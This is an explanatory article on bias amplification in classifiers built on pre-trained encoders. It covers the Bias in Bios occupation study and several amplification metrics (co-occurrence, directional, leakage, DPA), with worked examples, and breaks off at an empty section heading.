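# Bias amplification in classifiers built on biased pre-trained representations

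## Encoders, classifiers built on them, and what amplification means

Bias amplification occurs when the disparity between groups in a classifier's predictions exceeds the disparity in a stated baseline, usually the labels the classifier learned from. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might match a biography to an occupation or label a comment as abusive or harmless. Developers often build a classifier by adding a small part of their own to a large model that another team has already trained on text or images in bulk. A stereotype or blind spot in the large model may then reach every classifier built on it. Researchers disagree about whether the bias also grows in the classifier and what makes it grow.

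### The two-stage pipeline

The first stage is pre-training. Google trained BERT, an influential language model, to predict masked words in a sentence from the remaining words. The survey *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) points out that this training works because it relies on which words occur together, and that the model picks up the stereotypes in its training text for the same reason. Pre-training produces an encoder, a model that turns an input into a vector, or list of numbers (1,024 of them in RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT). This vector is the input's representation, or embedding. Inputs with similar meanings tend to receive vectors that lie close together.

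In the second stage, a developer gathers labelled examples, called the task data, and trains a head on them. The head is a small model that takes the vector as input and outputs a category. Often it is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight for each category, adds up the products, and picks the category with the highest total. The head has no access to the original text or image, so if the encoder has discarded details that distinguish inputs from some group, the head cannot recover them. The head can also use group membership to choose a category if the vector clearly encodes it.

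The developer also has to decide whether to update the encoder's weights during this second stage. With a frozen encoder, training changes only the head. Full fine-tuning updates the encoder too, and usually gives better accuracy. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, compared the two on RoBERTa-large over 11 text datasets. With 512 labelled examples, a plain linear head on the frozen encoder averaged 87.2% and full fine-tuning 93.2%; with up to 8,192 examples, the figures were 91.3% and 94.7%. Much of that difference comes from how the encoder is read, since a more elaborate readout of the same frozen weights, using many layers and prompts, reached 93.8% with 512 examples.

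Freezing lets one encoder serve many tasks at once, and a shared service can add a new task without a training job. With images, freezing can reduce accuracy only slightly. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image encoder of the same name and reports strong results across a range of vision tasks with the encoder frozen. The choice between freezing and fine-tuning matters for the study of bias because task training cannot alter a frozen encoder's associations, whereas fine-tuning might weaken, strengthen or preserve them. A finding about one arrangement therefore does not carry over to the other. The practicum *Natural Language Processing* (2026) makes this point about transfer experiments in general.

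### Error rates, and where to look for bias

Most measurements of bias in classifiers compare error rates between groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positive cases that the classifier finds. If a classifier assigns the label "nurse" to 85% of female nurses' biographies and 70% of male nurses' biographies, the TPR gap is 15 percentage points.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negative cases that the classifier wrongly marks positive. If a hate-speech filter flags 10 of 100 harmless posts that mention one group and 3 of 100 that mention another, the FPR gap is 7 percentage points. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services rely heavily on identity terms and tend to wrongly flag counter-speech and plain description that contain words such as "Blacks", "Jews" or "Muslims".

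A gap in error rates can also come from the test. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four large language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates that differ only in the group they name. Most of the apparent FPR disparities disappeared on these matched sentences. They had arisen because the full test suite contains reclaimed slurs for some groups but not others. One model still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, which is a TPR gap.

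These are all examples of classifier bias, a difference between groups in a trained classifier's predictions or errors. Encoder bias is a group-related association or distortion in the encoder itself, which researchers can measure before anyone has chosen a task. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) measured both in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. To measure encoder bias, they found the direction in the vector space along which nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", chiefly differ, then checked how far along that direction the vector for a first name lies. In all four language models tested, the vector moved towards the female end when the sentence gave the person a stereotypically feminine job such as nurse, and towards the male end for jobs such as comedian.

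On the classifier side, the same team inserted 470 first names into a fixed set of biographies and asked the models for each person's occupation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the true positive rate rose for dietitians and fell for pastors as the names became more feminine, although nothing else in the text had changed. These models answered a prompt and had no separately trained head, but the same distinction applies. Across occupations, the internal and external measures agreed only moderately.

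Much of the literature calls encoder bias "intrinsic" and classifier bias "extrinsic", but uses these terms loosely. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* reserves "extrinsic" for bias that enters with the fine-tuning data, so the term describes where the bias came from. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) observes that some researchers now classify a test by whether it comes before or after fine-tuning, so the same benchmark can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. "Encoder bias" and "classifier bias" specify only where bias is measured, whatever its origin.

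### Occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, a standard case for the whole subject, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied how to identify a person's current occupation from a written profile, a task close to what recruiters do online. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text that opens with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This gave 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. They took each person's gender from the pronouns and treated it as binary. They then removed the first sentence of each biography, which contains the job title, and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest.

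The team represented the text in three ways. The first, a bag of words, records which vocabulary words a biography contains and involves no pre-training. The second averages the fastText vectors of the biography's words, which were pre-trained on other web text, and feeds the average to a logistic regression. This is the simplest form of a frozen encoder with a classifier on top. The third is a recurrent neural network that takes the same fastText vectors as input and learns everything after them from the biographies. Each version had two variants, one using the full text and one using text from which the team had deleted the first name and words such as "he", "her" and "Mrs".

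In the study, an occupation's TPR gap (the women's true positive rate minus the men's) was closely correlated with the percentage of women in that occupation. Where women were scarce, the classifier correctly identified a smaller share of them than of the men, and the reverse held where men were scarce.

| Representation | Pre-trained part | Correlation of TPR gap with share of women, full text | Same, gender words deleted | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
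|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | None | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word embeddings | Word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | Word vectors, as input | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the team removed first names and exchanged the remaining gender words for their opposites.

Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and barely reduced accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, a bag-of-words classifier could still predict the subject's gender from the remaining text 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most predictive. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialise differently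 within an occupation, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. A correlation measures how closely the gap follows the imbalance and is little guide to how wide the gap is.

A lower TPR for the scarcer group has an arithmetical consequence, which the study proves as a theorem. Let *p* be women's share of an occupation, *w* the TPR for women and *m* the TPR for men. Among *N* people in the occupation there are *pN* women and (1 − *p*)*N* men. The classifier correctly identifies *w* × *pN* of the women and *m* × (1 − *p*)*N* of the men. *N* cancels, and women's share of the true positives is

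*wp* / (*wp* + *m*(1 − *p*)).

The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, a weighted average of *w* and *m*. If *w* is smaller than *m*, that average is larger than *w*, so the fraction equals *p* multiplied by a number below one, and women make up a smaller share of the true positives than of the occupation. If the rates were equal, the share would stay at *p*. The ratio of women to men is *p* / (1 − *p*) in the occupation, and among the true positives it is that figure times *w* / *m*. The same algebra holds for a majority group, but when the group is under-represented, the reduction in its share worsens an existing imbalance, which the study calls compounding.

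In the study's own example, women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier, given the full text, correctly identifies 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, it would correctly identify on average 606.3 men and 79.6 women. Women would therefore make up 11.6% of the 685.9 surgeons it correctly identifies.

That figure covers only the real surgeons whom the classifier recognises. A recruiter who contacted everyone with the predicted label "surgeon" would also reach people who are not surgeons, and the 11.6% does not measure how many of those people are women. The loss can build up if such systems are used in sequence. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which each round's true positives became the next round's candidates, and the gender imbalances widened over the rounds.

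### Present, inherited, amplified

The term "biased pre-trained model" can refer to three different findings. A bias is present when a measurement on the encoder detects it, as with the first-name vectors that drift towards one gender. A classifier has inherited the bias when part of the classifier's own bias would have been absent with a less biased encoder. Showing this bias transfer requires a comparison, ideally with a control encoder that differs only in the bias in question. Amplification is the further claim that the disparity in the classifier's predictions exceeds some baseline.

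These findings do not always occur together. An encoder may separate names by gender, but if the head gives that direction no weight, the classifier does not inherit the bias. A classifier may also inherit a bias and still show a smaller disparity than its training labels do. In the surgeon example, women's share shrank even though a bag of words has no pre-trained encoder to inherit bias from. The same can happen with tabular data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS dataset, which comes from a risk-scoring tool in American criminal justice. The model's predictions amplified the dataset's racial disparity by 20.58%. Amplification in a classifier built on a pre-trained encoder is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is at fault, because amplification can happen without one.

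### Amplified relative to what?

Amplification only has meaning relative to a baseline, usually the training labels. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, defines it as the group disparity in the model's predictions minus the disparity in the data. A positive result means the predictions have more of the same bias than the data. The formal metrics refine this subtraction.

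A second possible baseline is the population. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts women at 25.9% of American surgeons in 2025. The classifier's 11.6% is 3 points below the 14.6% in the test biographies, but more than 14 points below the workforce figure. Most of that larger gap arose before any training, through who has an online biography and whose biography the search found. The comparison with the workforce is rough, because the biographies date from crawls between 2014 and 2018 and are not limited to the United States. It may still reasonably be the one to use for questions about the hiring of surgeons, but measuring what the classifier did requires the comparison with the test biographies.

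The baseline for testing whether a classifier inherits bias from its encoder is the same classifier built on another encoder. This comparison holds the task data fixed and changes the representation, so a difference in the outcome points to the encoder, provided the encoders are otherwise comparable. The three representations in *Bias in Bios* are not comparable in this way, because they differ in size, architecture and how much of the text's word order they keep.

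Whether a model counts as amplifying bias can depend on the baseline. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted the language model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender, and recorded the gender it gave them. OLMo 3 overrepresented women compared with US labour statistics, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. They also compared it with its base version, before any fine-tuning. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of further training and 3.14 times as high after the last. The data for that first stage contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men in that data. In heavily male-dominated occupations, then, further training made female characters more common than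 in the base model, but not more common than women are in the workforce.

Other studies use other baselines. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compare a language model with its own earlier versions as it is retrained on biographies it generated, and find wider TPR gaps. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses word frequencies in clinical notes as its baseline and counts a difference as amplification when its direction departs from those frequencies. That is nearly the opposite of the definition in *BRIDGE the Gap*, published the same year, under which amplification runs in the same direction as the data.

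Even with the baseline named, the cause of the growth could be the encoder, the task data, or the way the classifier learns, and the biographies offer some evidence for each. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the recurrent network on text without the word "she" and then tested it on text with the word, it gave "she" more weight than a network that had seen the word throughout training. The network could not have learned this from the task data, and they attribute the effect to the pre-trained word vectors. But the TPR gaps follow the gender make-up of the occupations about as closely with a bag of words as with pre-trained vectors, which points to the task data. A shortage of women among the training examples also does not by itself explain why the classifier finds 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women. Unless the women's biographies are harder to recognise, something in the learning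 process has turned the imbalance in the training data into a difference in error rates.

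## Metrics that compare a classifier's predictions with its training data

To subtract the disparity in the labels from the disparity in the predictions, researchers must express each as a number. They have proposed several ways to do so, which can give conflicting results for the same classifier. Most come from computer vision, where datasets often record both what an image shows and the gender of the person in it, but the formulas apply equally to text.

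An invented classifier makes the differences easy to check. It sorts the biographies of 500 women and 500 men into surgeons and everyone else.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Real surgeons | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Real surgeons it finds | 36 | 112 | 148 |
| Others it wrongly labels surgeons | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Everyone it labels a surgeon | 40 | 130 | 170 |

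Assume that the training data had the same proportions as these 1,000 people, so their true labels can stand in for the training labels. The classifier's TPR is 36/60 = 0.60 for women and 112/140 = 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.20.

### Counting how often a label and a group occur together

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first metric of bias amplification. They used two image datasets: imSitu, which labels the activity in a picture and the person performing it, and COCO, which labels everyday objects. For each activity or object *o* and each group *g*, they compute the group's share of the images with that label:

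*s*(*o*, *g*) = (images with both *o* and *g*) / (images with *o* and any group).

They compute this share once from the training labels, as *s*, and once from a model's predictions on new images, as *ŝ*. The metric is

(1 / number of labels *o*) × Σ [*ŝ*(*o*, *g*) − *s*(*o*, *g*)],

where the sum covers only pairs in which *s*(*o*, *g*) is greater than 1 divided by the number of groups. With two genders, it covers whichever gender has more than half of the training images for an activity.

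In imSitu, women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions. Across all the activities, the mean amplification was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. It rose to 0.072 for activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the images. Amplification varied a good deal between activities, and only 45.75% of them showed any.

In the surgeon example, men's share rises from 70% (140/200) in the training data to 76.5% (130/170) in the predictions, a score of about +0.065. This calculation requires no true labels for the new data, provided that the new data resemble the training data.

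Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this metric. One is that its value depends on which group's predictions change. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men in a dataset are painting. A model that labels the women correctly but never labels a man as painting makes ten errors in the stereotyped direction and scores 40/40 − 40/50 = +0.20. A model that labels the men correctly but labels all 50 women as painting also makes ten such errors, but scores only 50/60 − 40/50 = +0.03.

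The metric can also associate an object with the wrong group when one group is larger. Men appear in about 71% of the COCO images that Wang and Russakovsky examined, but in only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The metric still treats ovens as a male object because 56% is more than half. The model linked ovens even more closely to women, and the metric gave this amplification a score of −0.10.

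A third fault is that the metric merges errors in predicting gender with errors in predicting objects. Men's share of images with keyboards rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. The excess came from the gender predictions, as the model labelled the person a man in 78% of the images that really contained a keyboard. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, at a rate of 0.20% against the true 0.32%.

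The same gender predictor labelled 75.6% of all people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its decision threshold until the two rates matched, and the overall amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, which suggests that much of what looked like learned stereotyping came from a badly set threshold. Zhao and colleagues' method, which was designed to correct amplification, reduced it only to 0.021.

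### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky's metric, directional bias amplification, has two scores. The attribute-to-task score measures how a person's group influences the predicted task label, as when a classifier labels men "surgeon" too often. The task-to-attribute score measures the reverse, as when a model labels a person a man because there is a keyboard in the picture.

For the attribute-to-task score, they compute for each group *a* and task label *t*

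Δ = P(predicted *t*, given *a*) − P(true *t*, given *a*).

If P(*a* and *t*) is greater than P(*a*) × P(*t*) in the training data, the group and the label occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and Δ enters the score unchanged. Otherwise, −Δ enters. The score is the average of these values over all pairs of group and label. The task-to-attribute score has the same form, with Δ = P(predicted *a*, given true *t*) − P(true *a*, given true *t*).

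In the surgeon example, if gender and being a surgeon were independent, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the sample would be male surgeons and 10% would be female surgeons. The real figures are 14% and 6%, so the surgeon label is associated with men. Among women, 12% are surgeons, but the classifier predicts 8%. The metric uses −Δ for women, so they contribute +0.04. Among men, 28% are surgeons, but the classifier predicts 26%, which contributes −0.02. The average is (0.04 − 0.02) / 2 = +0.01. This classifier never predicts gender, so it has no task-to-attribute score. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few systems have a good reason to predict gender.

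They tested the separation by hiding the people in COCO images behind masks. With less of the person visible, the attribute-to-task score fell, because there were fewer gender cues to influence the object labels. The task-to-attribute score rose, because the model had to guess gender from the surrounding objects. The 2017 metric also rose, so it would have misled anyone using it to judge whether masking protects object recognition from gender bias.

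### Why one classifier gets such different readings

The surgeon classifier's three scores are 0.065, 0.01 and 0.20. They differ largely because the metrics use different denominators. The co-occurrence metric divides by the number of people labeled "surgeon", which is 200 in the data and 170 in the predictions. The directional metric divides by everyone in each group, 500 women and 500 men. The TPR gap divides by the real surgeons, 60 women and 140 men, and leaves out the 22 people whom the classifier wrongly labeled as surgeons.

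Suppose the sample contained another 4,500 women and 4,500 men, none of them surgeons, and the classifier labelled them all correctly. Men's share of predicted surgeons would stay at 76.5% and the TPR gap at 0.20, but the directional score would drop from 0.01 to 0.001. A directional score close to zero may therefore mean only that the label is rare.

The scores also respond differently when a classifier predicts a label too rarely, as this one does with "surgeon" in both groups. The directional score counts the drop among men as a reduction in bias and subtracts it from the larger drop among women. With two groups and one label, the score is half the change in the difference between the groups' rates. That difference grows from 16 points in the data to 18 in the predictions.

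The TPR gap does not use a baseline from the training data. A second classifier might correctly label the same 36 women and 112 men as surgeons, but also wrongly label 24 other women and 28 other men as surgeons. Its totals would be 60 women and 140 men, exactly as in the data, so both amplification scores would be zero, but the TPR gap would still be 0.20. A recruiter who counted the men and women on the resulting list would find nothing wrong, even though a female surgeon would still be less likely than a male one to be on it.

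Comparing a single error rate across groups can also miss some errors. Wang and Russakovsky considered a classifier that is always right about men but mislabels some women. When it overpredicts a label for women, the false positive rates differ between the groups but the true positive rates don't. When it underpredicts the label, only the true positive rates differ. Overall accuracy differs in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but the amplification score has opposite signs in the two cases.

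### Signed scores, absolute scores and combinations of labels

Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so an average of zero may hide large changes. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) reports a signed task-to-attribute score of 0.7 for single labels in imSitu, on a scale where 100 equals a change of 1 in probability. The average size of the changes, ignoring sign, was 11.9.

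A developer can also game a signed score by pushing it below zero. In *OxonFair*, which describes a toolkit for enforcing fairness in classifiers, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that directly optimising such a score produces classifiers with a strong bias in the opposite direction. In the surgeon example, a classifier that gave the label to 200 women and no men would have a directional score of −0.28, which appears far better than zero. The toolkit therefore minimises the absolute change in each group's rate.

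Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also use absolute changes, and they extend the calculation to combinations of labels. In imSitu, men are the majority in images of unloading and in images set indoors, but women are the majority in images of unloading indoors. Metrics for single labels miss such patterns. For every combination *m* that occurs with a group *g* in both the training and the test data, the directional version of their multi-attribute metric computes the same Δ as before, then takes

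(1 / (number of groups × number of combinations)) × Σ |Δ|.

A second version does the same with the shares used in the 2017 metric. For both versions, the researchers report the variance of the changes as well as the mean, because a few combinations may account for most of the amplification.

A test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows that measuring combinations of labels can detect amplification that single-label metrics miss. The team assigned the digits to two arbitrary groups and turned some corner pixels white to stand in for labels. Each white pixel occurred equally often with both groups, but one pair of white pixels occurred with one of the groups 80% of the time. In the trained network's predictions, that figure rose to 92%. Every single-label metric gave 0.0, while the multi-attribute version of the 2017 metric gave 9.2, again on the scale of 100.

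The gap was also wide on COCO after the team balanced each object between men and women. The average absolute change was 5.5 for single objects and 21.9 when combinations were included. Some of that difference may be noise, because many combinations are rare and their shares fluctuate by chance. With absolute values, a chance change in either direction looks like amplification.

Absolute scores also fail to show whether a model amplifies a bias or reduces it. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, prove that the multi-attribute formula has this problem because it discards the sign. On COMPAS, the criminal-justice dataset, one model had a directional score of −0.078 and a multi-attribute score of +0.078. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, however, want a metric with an unambiguous ideal of zero, and a large negative score can also indicate harm, for instance if a model stops recognising women in an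 activity where they are the slight majority.

The surgeon example suggests a different problem. The classifier's average absolute change is (0.04 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.03. A more even-handed classifier that lowered both groups' rates by 4 points, to 8% for women and 24% for men, would have a signed score of zero but a worse absolute score of 0.04. The absolute score penalises it for predicting the label less often overall, which has little to do with gender. Reporting the signed change for each group and label separately avoids both problems but requires a long table.

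### Leakage, and why balanced labels can hide bias

If men and women occur equally often with every label, the 2017 metric is zero because no label has a majority group. Such data also contain no correlation between gender and label for a model to amplify, and Tokas and colleagues found that the directional metric was zero on their balanced datasets too. A model can still learn a lot about gender from data with balanced labels.

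Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking images but are not labelled, a model may come to use them as a sign of cooking. If children also appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then label too many women as cooking. Researchers cannot balance the dataset for the presence of children unless it is labelled.

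Leakage amplification is a metric based on how easily a person's gender can be guessed from labels alone. A second model, called an attacker, is trained to make the guess. Dataset leakage, λ_D, is the share of people whose gender the attacker guesses correctly from the true labels. Model leakage, λ_M, is the share whose gender another attacker guesses correctly from the classifier's outputs.

A direct comparison of the two would be unfair, because a classifier makes mistakes. Random mistakes blur the labels and make gender harder to guess. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the classifier with an imaginary one that is equally accurate but errs only at random. They flip true labels at random until these reach the classifier's own performance *a*, and measure leakage again:

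amplification = λ_M(*a*) − λ_D(*a*).

For *a* they use the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of real positives found.

| Training data | Leakage from true labels | Same, after random errors | Leakage from the model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
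| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time. None of these models had gender as an output. Balancing the training data removed nearly all the gender leakage from the labels but barely reduced the amplification.

On the original COCO data, the correction for accuracy accounts for 7.2 points of the model's excess leakage. The model leaks only 2.7 points more than the uncorrected labels do. Some of the excess may also come from a difference in the attackers' inputs. The attacker on the true labels received a yes or no for each label, while the attacker on the model received its raw numerical scores, which carry more information. The size of this effect cannot be determined from the published figures.

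For the surgeon classifier, the best attacker guesses "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for everyone else. Using the true labels, it guesses correctly for 140 men and 440 women, or 58.0%. Using the predictions, it guesses correctly for 130 men and 460 women, or 59.0%. The classifier's F1 score is 0.80, and randomly flipping one in eleven true labels lowers their F1 score to the same value. Using the flipped labels, the attacker is correct 56.5% of the time on average, compared with 59.0% for the predictions, so the amplification is about 2.5 points.

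Leakage has no direction, so it cannot separate the influence of gender on the task label from the influence of the task on a predicted gender. Each measurement is also only a lower bound, because a weak attacker can miss patterns that a stronger one would detect. On COCO, measured model leakage was 68.8% with a one-layer attacker and 71.0% with a two-layer attacker. Cutting the four-layer attacker's training data to a quarter lowered its result from 70.5% to 68.5%. Wang and colleagues consider these estimates stable, but a shift of 2 points is a fifth of the amplification they report for COCO. That amplification is the difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a bound in either direction.

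### Directional predictability amplification

Tokas and colleagues designed directional predictability amplification (DPA) to combine the strengths of the other metrics: a direction, a sign and some use on balanced data. For the attribute-to-task direction, one attacker predicts the true task labels from each person's group and another predicts the classifier's labels from the same information. Let *D* and *M* be their respective success, by a measure such as accuracy. Then

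DPA = (*M* − *D*) / (*M* + *D*).

In the reverse direction, attackers use the true task labels to predict both true and predicted gender. As with leakage, the true labels are first flipped at random until they are only as accurate as the classifier.

The division keeps the score between −1 and 1 and makes it relative. If bias rises from 0 to 0.05, DPA is 1, but if it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, DPA is about 0.03. The division also makes the score depend less on the attacker, because the ratio stays the same when a stronger attacker raises *M* and *D* by the same factor. In tests with attackers of many sizes, the relative score varied much less than a plain difference.

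Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking experiment on a balanced subset of COCO. As they hid more of each person, the model relied more on the background to predict gender, and the task-to-attribute DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The directional metric stayed at zero throughout. DPA also ranked nine image models trained on a balanced version of imSitu in the same order as a separate estimate of how strongly gender influenced their predictions. This is good evidence for DPA insofar as that estimate is reliable.

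DPA defines an unbiased dataset differently from the directional metric. Tokas and colleagues describe a firm that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants. These data are unbiased under the directional metric, because both groups have a hiring rate of 25%, but biased under DPA, because the four combinations of gender and outcome are unequal in size. Tokas and colleagues accept that the directional metric suits such cases better.

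The surgeon data are one of these cases. Most women and most men are not surgeons, so an attacker that maximises accuracy predicts "not a surgeon" for everyone and never uses gender. Its accuracy is 83.0% on the classifier's labels and 75.6% on the true labels after enough random flips to match the classifier's accuracy of 92.6%. DPA is then (0.830 − 0.756) / (0.830 + 0.756), or about +0.05. A classifier that made the same number of errors and also predicted 170 surgeons, but at equal rates for men and women, would get the same score. DPA based on accuracy therefore reflects the rarity of the label here and does not measure differences between men and women. A version that scored the accuracy of the attacker's probabilities would respond to those differences.

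The accuracy correction can reverse the sign of the score. For the model on COMPAS with a directional score of −0.078, DPA was +0.063. The model predicted race with about 69% accuracy, so the correction flipped 31% of the true labels and removed much of the bias in the baseline. A developer choosing between two models could reach opposite conclusions depending on the metric.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

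Two networks that differ only in the random seed of their training can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently, because training optimises for accuracy and leaves much else undetermined. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to recognise attributes in photographs of faces. The ranking by precision was consistent across runs, but the ranges for bias amplification and for the gap in false positive rates overlapped so much that the researchers could not tell which kind of network was fairest. When they varied the imbalance in the training data instead, the differences were large enough to distinguish from the noise. They also surveyed 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars.

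The test set also adds uncertainty. If the 1,000 people in the surgeon example are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the TPR gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, and the interval for the directional score of +0.01 runs from about −0.007 to +0.027. The sample is therefore enough to show that the classifier finds a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons, but not to establish directional amplification. Accounting for variation from retraining the classifier would widen both intervals. Leakage and DPA also vary with the random label flips and the training of the attackers.

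### The dispute over training labels as a target

These metrics all use the training data as their reference point, so if the labels record past discrimination, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly has zero amplification. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification reduces bias only to the level already present in the training set. The correction method of Zhao and colleagues explicitly aims for that level. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the predictions, and the method raised the predicted share to 20%. Complete success would have meant 33%, even if the training images were unrepresentative.

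Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the objection with COMPAS risk scores. They found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold for calling a defendant high-risk, but a large racial gap in false positives at every realistic threshold. The training labels came from arrest records, which reflect where the police looked as well as who committed crimes. The outcome is also unknown when the prediction is made, and support or supervision might change it. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that one could call a risk model without amplification "necessarily unfair" because it carries past bias forward.

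One defense of these metrics is that they measure the bias a model adds and are not a complete test of fairness. They can be used without agreement on what a fair distribution would be. They are also compatible with accuracy, because a perfectly accurate classifier amplifies no bias. By contrast, requiring a classifier to give men and women a label at equal rates forces errors whenever the true rates differ.

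That reply works best where the labels are plainly true or false. Whether a photograph contains a keyboard doesn't depend on anyone's prejudice, so a model that predicts more keyboards beside men than there are is wrong. Wang and Russakovsky also mention detecting automated accounts on social media, where a detector may be biased against names from certain regions. The reply works badly for hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the labels are often earlier human decisions.

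Another reply is to change the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky scored the same outputs from FitBERT, a version of BERT that fills in blanks in sentences, against three baselines. Its task-to-attribute score for occupations and pronouns was +0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against the frequencies in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The comparison shows how the score depends on the standard chosen, but not which standard is right. The objection is therefore a good reason not to define fairness as zero amplification, but amplification is still useful to measure. For the surgeon classifier, an employer would want the score against the labels to learn what training changed, and would have to judge separately whether 70% men is an acceptable starting point.

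### A current use, and the missing encoder

Researchers still use leakage amplification on classifiers built from large pre-trained encoders. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) applied it to CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They used 20,792 imSitu images of 200 activities and averaged the metric over five runs.

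| Classifier built on CLIP | Accuracy | Leakage amplification |
|---|---|---|
| No task training | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Trained head on CLIP's image vectors | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept bottleneck, strongest concepts only, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The version without task training compares an image's vector with the vectors of the activities' names and picks the closest. The concept bottleneck first scores each image for describable things such as "a stove", then predicts the activity from those scores. The last version keeps only the highest scores and adds training that penalises outputs from which an adversary can guess gender. Its amplification is 28% below the ordinary trained head's, and its accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Tong and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, so the half-point difference between the ordinary head and the plain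 concept bottleneck may not be meaningful.

They interpret the 7.12% as evidence of bias inherent in CLIP. The metric does not justify dividing the trained head's 8.68% into 7.12 points from the encoder and 1.56 from the task training, because the two classifiers differ in accuracy and the one without task training also relies on CLIP's text encoder. More importantly, all four rows use the same pre-trained model. A classifier built on a less biased encoder might leak gender just as much through the clothing, settings and companions that differ between men and women in the imSitu images. Wang and colleagues' results have the same limitation, since all their models started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

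The formulas above use only people's groups, their true labels and the classifier's outputs, so their values don't depend on whether the encoder or the head caused an error. Suppose that one encoder gives female surgeons vectors close to those of nurses, and the head misses 24 of the 60 as a result. Another encoder represents male and female surgeons equally well, but the head misses the same 24 women because it learned from too few examples like them. If the remaining predictions are also the same, both classifiers have a men's share of 76.5%, a directional score of +0.01 and a TPR gap of 0.20, although only the first would improve with a better encoder.

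## Separating the encoder's contribution from the task's

Researchers compare several classifiers to find out how much of a classifier's bias comes from its encoder. Studies differ in what they vary between the classifiers, so they also differ in what they can establish.

| Design | What varies | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Existing encoders, or occupations within one encoder | Whether encoder bias and classifier bias occur together | A common cause gives the same result |
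| Control encoder | The encoder | The effect of using one encoder rather than another on one set of task data | Encoders usually differ in more than bias |
| Training from scratch | Whether there is any pre-training | The effect of pre-training as a whole | Useful features disappear along with the bias |
| Editing the encoder | One property of one encoder | The effect of that edit | A null result may mean that the edit failed |
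| Crossing | Encoder and task data | Both effects, and whether each depends on the other | Cost, and results that hold only for the chosen encoders and data |
| Regression | Whatever happens to vary | How closely each factor tracks classifier bias when the other is constant | Omitted or badly measured variables |
| Mediation analysis | A cause that acts on both stages of training | How much of its effect passes through the encoder | The split is not unique |

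### Comparing scores

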